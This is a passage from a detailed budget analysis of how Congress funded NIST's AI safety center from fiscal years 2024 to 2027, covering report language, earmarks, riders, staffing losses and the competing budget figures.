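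The second lawsuit concerned Job Corps, a federal training program. In the FY2014 statement, Congress told the Department of Labor to give "due consideration" to contractors with good records. The department then limited one contract to small businesses, which shut out the company that held it. The company sued and lost for the same reason. If a request for NIST to report on AI testing appeared only in a committee report, an outside group that sued to enforce it would probably lose too.

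An agency may have to check three documents to find all its instructions for one year. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from the Consortium of Social Science Associations, explains that instructions in the earlier House and Senate reports apply to the final FY2026 agreement unless the agreement departs from them. The final statement did not need to repeat, for example, the Senate's instruction that the National Science Foundation's statistics office keep studying the cybersecurity workforce. An instruction on AI in either chamber's report would apply to NIST in the same way.

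The FY2026 statement also lists the purposes of the center's money as AI "research, standards, and testing". This covers most of what the center does and lets NIST decide which models to test, which dangers to test them for, and how to divide the money between testing and standards.

In the opening pages of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee lists AI, quantum information science and weather research among the fields it supports at three agencies, including NIST. The passage expresses a priority but gives NIST no specific task.

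Some general instructions in the FY2026 agreement could affect the center as much as an instruction about AI. Agencies must notify the committees 45 days before issuing layoff notices, and they may reorganize their activities only as the agreement provides. The center depends on a few specialists, and the notice would give the committees time to object before the center lost any of them to layoffs.

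### Riders

A rider is a provision in the text of an appropriations act that restricts or directs the use of money. It often begins "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to", followed by the activity Congress wants to stop. Since 2011, for example, a rider has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies unless NASA meets certain conditions.

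Riders bind agencies, but they usually expire with the fiscal year. Stiff writes that courts presume a provision in an appropriations act is temporary unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, most often with the word "hereafter". An opponent of the center could stop its work with one sentence in the CJS act, but would normally have to get it enacted again every year.

Since the center was founded, Congress does not appear to have enacted any rider aimed at NIST's AI work or at Biden's now-revoked 2023 AI order.

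When the House took up the FY2026 bill in January 2026, members submitted 40 amendments, according to the list in House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6938* (2026). None concerned AI or NIST. One would have barred the National Science Foundation from supporting painful research on cats and dogs, and others concerned guns, Venezuelan oil and the Colorado River. The House then adopted a rule that allowed no floor amendments and waived all points of order against the bill, including any against unauthorized spending.

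The center has thus not been restricted, but it also has no protection in the text, unlike NIST's Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise smaller manufacturers. Congress's FY2024 act reserves $175 million for the partnership. In April 2025 the Department of Commerce moved to stop renewing its agreements with ten of the partnership's centers. The Senate committee responded in its FY2026 bill with a sentence requiring the Secretary to renew the agreements in every state and Puerto Rico, and highlighted the new wording as "bill language" in its summary of the bill.

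### Protections in reports or in law

By late 2026, science advocates were pressing Congress for stronger protections in the FY2027 spending bills. They worried that the administration would delay or redirect research money Congress had already appropriated. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Irene Ngun's 19 November analysis for the Stand Up for Science Foundation, compared the two chambers' proposals. It mostly concerned the National Science Foundation (NSF).

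The administration had proposed closing NSF's directorate for social and behavioral science. The Senate committee rejected the closure in its report, while the House committee did not mention it. Senators also noted that the administration had not complied with earlier limits on cuts to individual directorates. Ngun welcomed the Senate's language but wanted stronger oversight provisions in the final bills.

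The Senate's complaint casts doubt on the usual assumption that agencies follow report language to stay on good terms with appropriators. If an agency has already ignored a limit in one report, repeating it in another may achieve little. Putting the limit in the appropriations act would make it a legal requirement that GAO and the courts could apply.

Binding text also has drawbacks. Both chambers must agree on it and the president must sign it, and an agency cannot easily adjust if its needs change during the year. For the center, a fixed sum for one type of test could become a problem within months as AI models improve. A funding minimum for the whole center would leave its staff free to choose the tests.

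Senators put some protections in the text of their FY2027 CJS bill. The committee's explanatory statement describes a general provision meant to ensure that the Justice Department distributes grants on time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill (2026), dated 12 November, also makes the amounts in a table of economic development programs binding. But the House bill omits the sentence that would have required Commerce to renew its agreements with the manufacturing centers.

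The House and Senate had not settled their differences by early December, and the continuing resolution funding agencies in the meantime was due to expire on 11 December. Congress could set a minimum funding level for the center by adding one clause to the STRS paragraph, but the House bill does not include such a clause.

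## The first $10 million: fiscal years 2024 and 2025

The AI Safety Institute had no dedicated appropriation for its first four months. In March 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, but NIST had to take that money from its other research. The Biden administration then asked for $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work in FY2025. Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution that kept NIST's research funding flat.

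### New duties a month into the budget year

President Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, a month into fiscal year 2024. NIST said the order gave it "significant responsibilities" for AI research and for filling gaps in technical guidance. The order gave NIST 270 days to publish several guidelines, including one on red-teaming.

The order provided no money, and Congress had not finished its FY2024 bills. NIST therefore operated under a continuing resolution based on the previous year's budget, which predated the institute. All of NIST's AI work then had a base of $35.0 million and 28 staff positions, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024).

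### The senators' letter

On 5 January 2024, four senators wrote to the leaders of the Senate's CJS subcommittee to ask for $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). They were Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington.

Some accounts list different signers. The law firm Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) names Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, instead of Cantwell. Schumer supported the money and later said he had fought for it, but the name on the letter is Cantwell's.

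In their letter, the senators wrote that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and in evaluating what models can do, to help form a joint research center on evaluation methods and safety, and to support the institute's consortium of outside organizations. They did not divide the $10 million among these uses or specify how many people NIST would hire.

Two days later, House and Senate leaders announced an overall limit on nondefense spending for the year. Appropriators still had to divide it among agencies, so the CJS bill was open to negotiation when the senators made their request.

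### Where the $10 million came from

Biden signed the CJS bill on 9 March 2024 as part of a $460 billion package. In a press release published by Senate Democrats, Schumer announced "up to $10 million" for the institute and called it a down payment. The four signers of the January letter welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" without saying that this was a maximum, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

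Congress had cut NIST's research funding from $890.5 million to $857.2 million, and the institute's $10 million had to come out of the smaller sum. Both announcements could give the impression that Congress had added the money to NIST's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by the acting head of NIST's program coordination office, described the plan as a "reprogramming" of base research money.

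If the institute received the full $10 million, the rest of NIST's research had about $847 million, $43 million (5 percent) less than all of NIST's research had received the year before. NIST also had less choice about where to cut because it planned, in line with the explanatory statement, to hold 16 other activities at their FY2023 levels. These ranged from quantum science and cybersecurity to research on pyrrhotite, a mineral that makes concrete foundations crumble.

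The account that pays for the institute nevertheless grew that year, from $953 million to $1.08 billion. All of the growth came from earmarks, which rose by about $160 million, 16 times the most that NIST could give the institute.

### The 10 percent cut and NIST's buildings

NIST's total budget fell from $1.627 billion to $1.460 billion in FY2024, a cut of more than 10 percent that supporters of the institute often cited. More than half of the reduction was in earmarks. Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget fell by about $75 million, or 6 percent.

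Most of that $75 million came from maintenance. Congress cut funding for NIST's own facilities from $130 million to $87.8 million, although the agency already had a repair backlog of more than $1 billion. Recurring costs would take $54.6 million of the new amount, leaving about $33 million for repairs and other projects.

NIST's buildings had been in poor condition for years. In 2023, a study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that roughly two-thirds of the agency's facilities in Maryland and Colorado failed to meet acceptable standards, according to Physics World's *From ‘national treasure’ to ‘failing facilities’*. Thomas (2023) reported in *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities* that the study endorsed a plan to more than triple NIST's construction and maintenance budget.

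In March 2024, three days before Biden signed the spending package, the Washington Post published an investigation of NIST. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees, who described black mold, repeated blackouts, leaks, floods and unreliable internet, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

These conditions affected the institute's prospects because testing AI models requires dependable power and networks, and because the institute was competing for money with repairs that NIST had postponed for years. But the money for buildings is in a separate account, so taking $10 million from research did not reduce the repair budget.

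### The request for FY2025

The administration sent Congress NIST's next request on 11 March 2024, two days after Biden signed the FY2024 package. It wanted to raise NIST's AI budget from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and its AI positions from 28 to 72. NIST had prepared these figures before Congress finished the FY2024 bill, so the $35.0 million base did not reflect the institute's new allowance.

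The $47.7 million increase would have paid for the institute and for broader AI work at NIST. The institute would develop evaluations, benchmarks and methods for reducing dangerous capabilities. The broader work would include technical guidance and help for organizations using NIST's risk-management framework. NIST did not give separate amounts for the two.

Several accounts nevertheless counted the whole increase as money for the institute. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) and Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *FY 25 Budget Requests Released* both reported $50 million for the institute, probably by rounding up the $47.7 million. The Office of Management and Budget's figure of $65 million covered AI across the whole Department of Commerce.

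Of the 44 new positions, 14 were for computer scientists, 12 for information technology specialists and 10 for social scientists. The rest were for program managers and support staff. The computer scientists would have earned between about $99,000 and $164,000 a year. Pay and benefits would have taken only $5.7 million of the first year's increase, partly because NIST expected to fill the positions gradually. Research and development contracts would have taken $13.5 million.

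NIST forecast that with the increase, it would evaluate three benchmarks on newly built AI test systems in 2025 and 12 in 2029. Without the increase, it expected to evaluate none in any of those years. Agencies have an incentive to understate what they could do without more money, and the center later built new test environments without receiving the increase.

The request depended on Congress giving up its earmarks. NIST proposed to drop $394.8 million in outside projects and spend the savings on its own priorities. These included AI, but the administration wanted more money, $178.3 million, to modernize a building where NIST maintains the radiation measurements that keep mammograms accurate.

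### The coalition letter and the committee bills

On 23 April 2024 more than 80 organizations asked Congress to provide the full $47.7 million. The signers of the letter, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Groups that often disagree with such companies also signed, including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the American Civil Liberties Union.

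The signers welcomed the $10 million but argued that the cut to NIST's overall budget would make its AI work hard to sustain. The Federation of American Scientists quoted its leader, Dan Correa, as saying that "to pinch pennies now would be a shortsighted mistake". The institute had support from industry as well as safety groups, but the coalition did not identify another program for appropriators to cut.

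The House and Senate committees proposed different budgets that July. The House committee's bill would have given NIST $1.42 billion, about $40 million less than in FY2024, according to the Computing Research Association (2024). It included $1.00 billion for STRS, $80 million less than the year before. In its report, the committee gave specific attention to detecting AI-generated material and declined to fund NIST's work on climate change and diversity.

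The Senate Appropriations Committee's more generous bill, *S. 4795* (2024), would have given NIST $1.53 billion, an increase of $74.8 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had helped organize the April letter, praised the committee for including money to support the institute.

The totals in the two bills, neither of which became law, were $110 million apart. They are a poor measure of what each committee wanted for AI, because the FY2024 figures that both committees started from included $303 million in earmarks. A committee could therefore have changed NIST's total without changing the agency's research budget.

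### What the full-year continuing resolution did

FY2025 began on 1 October 2024 under a temporary continuing resolution. On 15 March 2025, President Trump signed the *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025*, which funded the government until 30 September. It was only the fourth full-year continuing resolution since FY2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*.

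Section 1101 of the act funded each program covered by the FY2024 CJS act at its FY2024 level, under the same conditions, unless another section provided otherwise. On its own, Section 1101 would have given STRS $1.08 billion again, including the $222.8 million that had gone to earmarks.

Section 1301 replaced that figure with $857,159,000, the amount NIST had received for its own research in FY2024. Congress had therefore removed the earmarks and the money for them. Section 1111 canceled the legal effect of the old earmark instructions, which might otherwise have required NIST to set aside money for outside projects from the smaller total.

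The act provided no new money or instructions for AI, and section 1105 continued the FY2024 act's requirements and conditions. Section 1113 gave the Department of Commerce 45 days, until 29 April, to send the appropriators a spend plan.

The table shows how these decisions changed NIST's budget, in millions of dollars.

| | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 request | FY2025 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
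| Research (STRS without earmarks) | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 | 857.2 |
| Facilities without earmarks | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 | 87.8 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Earmarks in research and facilities accounts | 394.8 | 303.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,157.0 |

NIST's total appropriation fell by 21 percent in FY2025 because Congress dropped earmarks for outside projects, while funding for NIST's own programs did not change. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* likewise attributes that year's reductions in CJS accounts to the loss of earmarks. The Biden administration had proposed dropping the outside projects, but Congress did not give NIST any of the savings.

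Even with flat funding, NIST had to economize because it had to absorb rising costs within the same total. In its request, the agency had estimated that inflation would add $26 million to the cost of its existing STRS programs in FY2025, more than twice the institute's maximum allowance.

NIST had also lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through resignation and early-retirement programs and cuts to probationary staff, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025). That figure covers the whole agency, so it does not show how many worked at the institute.

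### How much the institute received

The evidence supports a maximum of $10 million for FY2024. In a June 2024 presentation, with less than four months of the fiscal year left, Szakal still described reprogramming "up to $10M" as something NIST would do. One heading listed $10.0 million for AI, which suggests that NIST planned to use the full allowance, but the presentation does not record what NIST spent.

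The FY2025 figure is harder to interpret because the instruction allowing up to $10 million was in the FY2024 explanatory statement, and Congress did not write a new one. In May 2025, a smaller coalition of 24 organizations told appropriators that the full-year resolution had extended the arrangement through September. Their letter, published by Public Knowledge (2025), repeated the request for $47.7 million because the new administration had not yet published a detailed budget for NIST. Anthropic had joined the coalition, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were no longer among the signers.

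The coalition's reading is plausible, because the resolution generally continued the previous year's terms. But the instruction was not binding in either year, so the amount still depended on NIST's plan.

In June 2025, eight days after Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, Szakal reported that NIST planned to invest $10.0 million of its base research money in AI that year. The presentation did not name the center, but the money was probably the center's. The amount equals the center's allowance, and the planned work included developing test methods. It cannot have been NIST's whole AI budget, which had a base of $35.0 million before the institute received any money. Some of the $10.0 million may have gone to other AI programs, because the planned work also included technical guidance and standards, which other parts of NIST produce too.

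A later press account supports this interpretation. In July 2026, FedScoop reported that the center had received $10 million in FY2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. The article does not distinguish between money the center was allowed, money NIST assigned to it and money it spent.

Those amounts could differ considerably within a single year. NIST does not have to use all of its STRS money in the year Congress provides it, and it carried $145.7 million from FY2023 into FY2024. If the institute hired slowly in 2024, it could have spent much of its $10 million the following year. The full-year resolution required monthly reports to Congress on how much money agencies had committed, but only by account, so the center's share would not appear separately.

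The best estimate is that NIST set aside about $10 million for the center each year. The $20 million total is less than half the increase the Biden administration sought for NIST's AI work in FY2025 alone.

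## The cuts proposed in 2025 and what Congress enacted: fiscal year 2026

In June 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget to $831.9 million for FY2026. Congress rejected most of the cuts and raised the total to $1.85 billion, but nearly all the increase went to earmarks. Money for NIST's own research fell slightly. Under the instructions that accompanied the act, NIST could still give the center at most $10 million.

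### The June 2025 request

Two proposals accounted for the whole reduction in NIST's own programs. The administration wanted to end federal funding for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which received $175 million a year, and to cut $150 million from STRS, the research account that pays for the center. NIST requested no increase for any program. Funding would have stayed at $37 million for Manufacturing USA, which supports institutes where companies and universities develop production technology, and at $87.8 million for maintenance of NIST's buildings.

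Of the proposed research cut, $125.5 million would have come from the laboratories, $20.7 million from standards coordination and programs that span several laboratories, and $3.8 million from central computer and financial systems.

NIST planned to reduce or end work on subjects including environmental measurement, nanomaterials, computational chemistry, atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics, health science and standards for health records technology. It would have run fewer programs at its neutron research center, which more than 3,000 researchers use in a typical year. It also proposed to close its greenhouse gas measurement program and the Baldrige program, which gives a national award to well-managed organizations.

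The laboratories' appropriation would have fallen by 17 percent, and their spending by more. In FY2024 NIST committed $858.1 million to laboratory programs, $115 million more than Congress had appropriated for them that year, because it also had money left from earlier years. For FY2026 it expected to have only the new appropriation of $618.0 million, 28 percent less than it committed in FY2024.

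NIST said it would protect AI, among other subjects. It presented the cuts as a way to concentrate on "critical and emerging technologies", with AI and quantum information science as its main examples. Its AI plans included technical guidelines, contributions to voluntary standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, and research to "enable U.S. dominance in AI technologies". NIST gave no dollar amounts for this work, so the request does not show whether its AI budget would have grown or shrunk.

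NIST's chapters on STRS do not mention the center under either its old or new name. A year earlier, the Biden administration had requested $47.7 million in new AI money, partly for the center. Lutnick gave the center new duties in the same month as the Trump administration's request, so the omission does not mean that the administration planned to close it. But the administration did not ask Congress for any money for those duties.

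### Why published figures for the cut differ

Some accounts put the proposed cut to NIST at about $325 million and others at about $628 million. Both figures are correct, but the accounts measure the cut from different years.

NIST measured the cut from its FY2024 budget of $1,460.0 million, which makes the cut $628.1 million, or 43 percent. MeriTalk measured from the FY2025 budget of $1,156.9 million and reported a cut of $325 million, which is 28 percent.

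The two figures differ by $303.1 million, the amount of the FY2024 earmarks, which were no longer in NIST's budget by June 2025. The remaining $325 million consisted of the $175 million for the manufacturing partnership and the $150 million for research.

The smaller figure therefore better describes the cut the administration wanted to make to NIST's budget at that point. The center has no money in the manufacturing account, so only the $150 million research cut could have affected it directly.

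Sources also differ slightly on the size of the request. The Congressional Research Service lists it as $833.4 million. Its figure for STRS is $1.5 million higher than NIST's, the same amount that NIST expected the Justice Department to transfer for work on law enforcement standards.

### The House bill

Leading appropriators in both parties signaled that they disagreed with the administration's proposed deep cuts to science, according to AIP's *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025). But the House and Senate committees treated NIST's research quite differently.

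The House CJS subcommittee approved $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million more than in FY2025. MeriTalk wrote that the subcommittee had decided to "toss aside" the proposed cuts. That was true of the manufacturing partnership, since the bill's total was enough to cover its full $175 million.

The subcommittee in effect accepted the president's proposed $150 million cut to research and then added a larger sum for outside projects. Its $980 million for STRS included nearly $273 million in earmarks, which left about $707 million for NIST's own research, the same amount the president had requested. Without earmarks, the bill would have given NIST about $1.01 billion, roughly $150 million less than the agency had in FY2025.

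The full House Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 10 September 2025 by 34 votes to 28, and it wanted NIST to focus on AI and on the disclosure of software vulnerabilities (Friedman, 2025, *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill*). The bill would have given CJS agencies overall 2.7 percent less than in FY2025 but 19 percent more than the president wanted (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

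In the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the majority welcomed the administration's plans to reorganize the government but kept the agencies' existing structure because the committees that write authorizing laws had not yet considered them.

### The Senate bill and its instructions on AI testing

The Senate Appropriations Committee issued a bill on 17 July 2025 with $1.60 billion for NIST. In its summary, the committee explicitly rejected the $150 million research cut. The bill provided $1.01 billion for STRS, including earmarks, kept the manufacturing partnership at $175 million, and continued the greenhouse gas program that NIST had proposed to close.

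The Senate Appropriations Committee's report, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), recommended giving CAISI $6 million for AI research, standards and testing, and keeping NIST's other AI research at its FY2024 funding level. The $6 million was less than the $10 million maximum of the previous two years, but the committee stated it as a fixed sum, so NIST would have had less excuse for giving the center a smaller amount.

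In return, the senators directed NIST to prioritize testing AI for capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and mentioned cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern. They encouraged the agency to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release, and to work toward doing so with companies during FY2026.

The committee also instructed NIST to assess the capabilities of foreign models, especially Chinese ones, and their possible risks to national security. NIST was to develop ways to compare these models with American ones and track how computing power, data and better algorithms contributed to progress. The committee wanted regular unclassified assessments for policymakers. Lutnick had assigned similar work to CAISI six weeks earlier, but the committee addressed its instruction to NIST as a whole.

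The committee also supported a national database of AI-generated content, encouraged NIST to hold a prize competition within a year for new ways to identify such content, and asked for research on AI-enabled fraud. It did not set aside money for these tasks, so NIST would have had to pay for them from the center's $6 million, its other AI funds or the rest of its research budget.

Any of these instructions that the negotiators did not change would carry over to the final agreement. The center could therefore receive assignments from the Senate report even though the final statement set its funding limit.

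The Senate committee also complained that the Department of Commerce, NASA and the National Science Foundation had all failed to provide "substantive" spend plans for FY2025. In response, its bill reduced the three agencies' authority to transfer funds. The committee also told NIST to supply a detailed plan for its most important laboratory programs. The lack of a proper plan for FY2025 helps explain why the center's actual allocation that year is so hard to establish.

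### The shutdown and the January agreement

Neither bill had become law when FY2026 began on 1 October 2025. Congress had not passed a continuing resolution either, so much of the government shut down for 43 days. The resolution that ended the shutdown on 12 November funded NIST at the previous year's rate until 30 January 2026, without the cut the president had proposed.

Negotiators released their agreement on 5 January. The White House announced its support on 7 January, although the bill gave NIST more than twice what the president had requested. The House passed the bill by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later, according to Federal Budget IQ. Trump signed it on 23 January.

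Congress had not finished all of its other spending bills, and another partial shutdown began at the end of the month, but NIST already had its full-year appropriation. Tech Policy Press (2026) described the broader FY2026 package as largely rejecting the proposed science cuts and explicitly supporting AI research and standards.

The final agreement was closer to the Senate's position on research. NIST's own research received $843.9 million, about $137 million more than in either the president's request or the House bill. This restored roughly nine-tenths of the proposed $150 million cut. The construction account exactly matched the Senate committee's figure. The manufacturing partnership kept its $175 million, and the negotiators barred any reduction in its number of active centers.

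### What the $1.85 billion contained

Supporters of the agreement emphasized NIST's total funding. In its summary of the final bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee said the $1.85 billion was meant to maintain American leadership in fields such as quantum information science and AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation highlighted the increase from $1.16 billion and compared the funding to a seed "that will grow a forest".

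Earmarks made up $663.2 million, more than a third of the total. The act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), provides $1,249.2 million for STRS but reserves $405.3 million of it for listed outside projects. The construction account has $385.9 million, of which $257.9 million is for other institutions' buildings.

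The table uses the figures that Christopher Szakal, then acting head of policy and planning at NIST, presented with the agency's budget director in March 2026. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted | Change from FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research (STRS without earmarks) | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 |
| Facilities without earmarks | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
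| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Earmarks in research and facilities accounts | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | +663.2 |
| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | +690.2 |

Earmarks made up 96 percent of the increase. Excluding them, NIST's budget rose by $27 million, or about 2 percent, all of it for its buildings.

NIST needed the $128 million for buildings. About $57 million would go to recurring costs. The agency planned to spend the rest on roofs, structural repairs and utilities, and to begin modernizing the central plant that serves its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. More reliable buildings could help everyone who works there, including people who test AI systems, but this money does not pay for the center's staff or computing.

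Federal Budget IQ correctly reported that NIST's research account, STRS, had grown by $392 million since FY2025, but the part NIST could spend on its own research shrank by 1.5 percent. That part was also 5 percent below its FY2023 level, before adjusting for inflation.

The earmarks are large because of NIST's place in the CJS bill as well as its mission. Members put more than $1.7 billion of outside projects into the bill, by Federal Budget IQ's count, and almost two-fifths of that money was in NIST's accounts. The $405.3 million in STRS was well above the House bill's $273 million, probably because the negotiators accepted projects from both chambers.

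### Whether NIST's AI work received a large increase

In the explanatory statement, the negotiators set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and a maximum of $10 million for CAISI. The wording that Federal Budget IQ quotes makes the $55 million a minimum, although ARI described it as a maximum.

Congress allowed the center at most $10 million, the same maximum as in FY2024. In June 2026 Szakal gave the center's existing budget as $11.0 million, so NIST may have added about $1 million from elsewhere. Even that would be small compared with the 60 percent increase in NIST's total.

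The total change in NIST's AI budget depends partly on whether the $55 million includes the center's $10 million. It probably does. Members of Congress who asked for more money later in 2026 counted the $10 million as part of the $55 million, and the negotiators described the center's money as a way to expand NIST's AI efforts, which the $55 million already covered in general terms. The Senate committee's wording from July offers some support for counting the two separately, since the committee gave the center $6 million and provided other AI research funding "in addition", but the negotiators replaced those amounts in January.

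As a rough comparison, NIST's earlier AI base of $35.0 million plus the institute's full $10 million would have totaled about $45 million in FY2024.

If the $55 million includes the center's money, NIST's AI budget rose from about $45 million by about $10 million, or 22 percent. If the center's money is separate, the total was $65 million and the increase was about $20 million. Both estimates assume that NIST and the appropriators counted the same programs as AI, which may not be true. The negotiators wrote that the $55 million was for "ongoing" work, so it may be roughly what NIST was already spending.

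NIST's AI work may therefore have gained $10 million, $20 million, or nothing. It did not grow in proportion to the agency's headline budget in any of these cases. The $55 million was about 3 percent of NIST's total budget and 6.5 percent of the money for its own research.

The agreement favored AI over other NIST research but provided no new research money, so any increase for AI also had to come out of a smaller research budget. In March, Szakal reported that NIST would protect critical and emerging technologies, communications, cybersecurity and measurement services from the reduction and spread it across its other work. An extra $10 million for AI would have increased the cuts to that other work from $13.3 million to $23.3 million.

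### Staff losses before the budget passed

NIST lost hundreds of employees in 2025, but the proposed FY2026 budget was not the direct cause. Most of the known losses came before Congress received the full request, and NIST's research funding was flat that year.

Trump froze most federal hiring on 20 January 2025. The administration then offered federal employees pay through September if they agreed to resign, and agencies began dismissing probationary employees, who are usually new to their jobs and have fewer protections. By May, NIST had lost about 420 people through resignations, dismissals and early retirements, and the freeze made it harder to replace them.

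NIST's research account paid for the equivalent of 2,650 full-time employees in FY2024. If all 420 people who left had worked full-time on research funded by that account, the research workforce would have shrunk by about 16 percent. The actual reduction was probably smaller, because the 420 came from the whole agency, which also has manufacturing and semiconductor staff.

Separately from these losses, NIST's June request proposed eliminating 680 positions across the agency. Of these, 579 were in the research account, where positions would have fallen from 2,793 to 2,214. The account would have kept the equivalent of 2,007 full-time employees, 24 percent fewer than in FY2024.

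NIST wrote that the 680 positions to be eliminated included vacant ones and that it would not refill some others, so the cut would not have meant laying off 680 people. NIST also expected to spend less on cybersecurity, biological measurement and infrastructure research because of "workforce changes in 2025". The request would have made some existing losses permanent, so adding the 420 departures to the 680 positions would count some jobs twice.

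The proposal may still have led some employees to leave later in 2025 because they expected their programs to close. There is no good count of such departures. The White House published an outline of the budget, including the $325 million cut to NIST, at the beginning of May, so the proposal could account for few of the departures that NIST had already recorded by then.

When Congress rejected most of the research cut in January 2026, it removed the financial reason for eliminating those positions, but it did not bring back the people who had left. In its July 2025 report, the Senate Appropriations Committee had encouraged NOAA, the weather and ocean agency, to fill critical vacancies quickly and told it to submit a staffing plan within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but it gave NIST no similar instruction.

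## A larger request for the center inside a smaller NIST budget: fiscal year 2027

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11 million to about $27 million in FY2027 while cutting the research account that pays for it. The request would cut about $132 million from NIST's programs outside AI. By early December Congress had not passed an FY2027 CJS bill, and NIST was operating under a continuing resolution.

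### How the center could grow while its account shrank

The administration requested $853.9 million for all of NIST, $993.2 million less than in FY2026. Earmarks made up two-thirds of the reduction. The administration also proposed ending the $175 million manufacturing partnership, for the second year in a row. It wanted to cut $40.2 million from NIST's facilities and $114.7 million from the agency's own research, which would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

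Because STRS is a lump sum, an increase for one program within a fixed total has to come from the others. In FY2026 the center had $11.0 million and the rest of NIST's research had $832.9 million. In his June presentation, Szakal showed $28.0 million of the requested total going to the center, which would leave $701.2 million for the other programs, $131.7 million (16 percent) less than in FY2026.

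The $17.0 million increase for AI accounts for about an eighth of the other programs' loss. If the administration had requested the same total without that increase, those programs would still have lost $114.7 million.

The $28.0 million figure is probably about $1 million too high. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing, only $16.053 million of the increase was for expanding the center. The other $947,000 was an adjustment to the budget for all of NIST's AI work, mostly for rising costs. NIST put the center's total at $27 million in its budget submission. The programs outside AI would lose $131.7 million either way, because the whole $17.0 million increase would go to AI.

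Those programs would lose more in practice because their costs are rising. NIST estimated that it needed another $14.3 million to continue its existing research in FY2027. The request was $145.1 million, or 18 percent, less than the programs outside AI would need to continue unchanged.

The table shows the proposed changes within STRS, leaving out earmarks. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Program | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change |
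|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, including the center | 56.0 | 73.0 | +17.0 |
| Quantum science and technology | 90.0 | 62.0 | −28.0 |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | 57.4 | 38.0 | −19.4 |
| Communications and networks | 47.2 | 43.1 | −4.1 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 85.0 | −3.0 |
| Fundamental and applied measurement research | 253.1 | 204.5 | −48.6 |
| Measurement services | 78.9 | 80.2 | +1.3 |
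| Exploratory measurement research | 25.4 | 20.0 | −5.4 |
| Advanced manufacturing research | 43.4 | 35.9 | −7.5 |
| Resilience and fire research | 51.2 | 42.2 | −9.0 |
| Center for Neutron Research | 53.3 | 45.3 | −8.1 |
| Total | 843.9 | 729.2 | −114.7 |

The request would cut quantum science and biotechnology by about a third, although Szakal's slides list them among the investments NIST would "protect". For quantum science, this would reverse an increase from $62 million to $90 million that NIST had made a year earlier. Fundamental and applied measurement research would lose the most money. Its funding had already fallen from $309.9 million in FY2025, and the request would leave it a third below that level.

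The administration proposed eliminating no positions in the research account, after proposing to eliminate 579 a year earlier. NIST would instead save on contracts, equipment, supplies and grants. In quantum science, for example, $12.3 million of the savings would come from grants.

AI positions had already risen from 81 in FY2025 to 93 in FY2026, while total positions in the account fell from 2,675 to 2,450.

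### The $10 million and $11 million figures for FY2026

NIST put the center's FY2026 budget at $11 million, $1 million more than the $10 million maximum in the explanatory statement. It put the budget for all its AI work at $56.0 million, also $1 million more than the statement's $55 million minimum.

The same $1 million probably explains both differences. If the center's money is part of the AI total, the rest of NIST's AI work comes to $45 million by either count, and the extra $1 million is all in the center's budget. This supports the view that Congress meant the $10 million to be part of the $55 million.

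NIST does not explain where the extra $1 million came from. It may have added money from elsewhere in the account, or counted existing work or overhead that the appropriators left out.

NIST's submission also shows that its total AI funding grew from $51.0 million to $56.0 million that year. A comparison with NIST's older $35.0 million base would overstate this $5 million increase.

### What the extra money would buy

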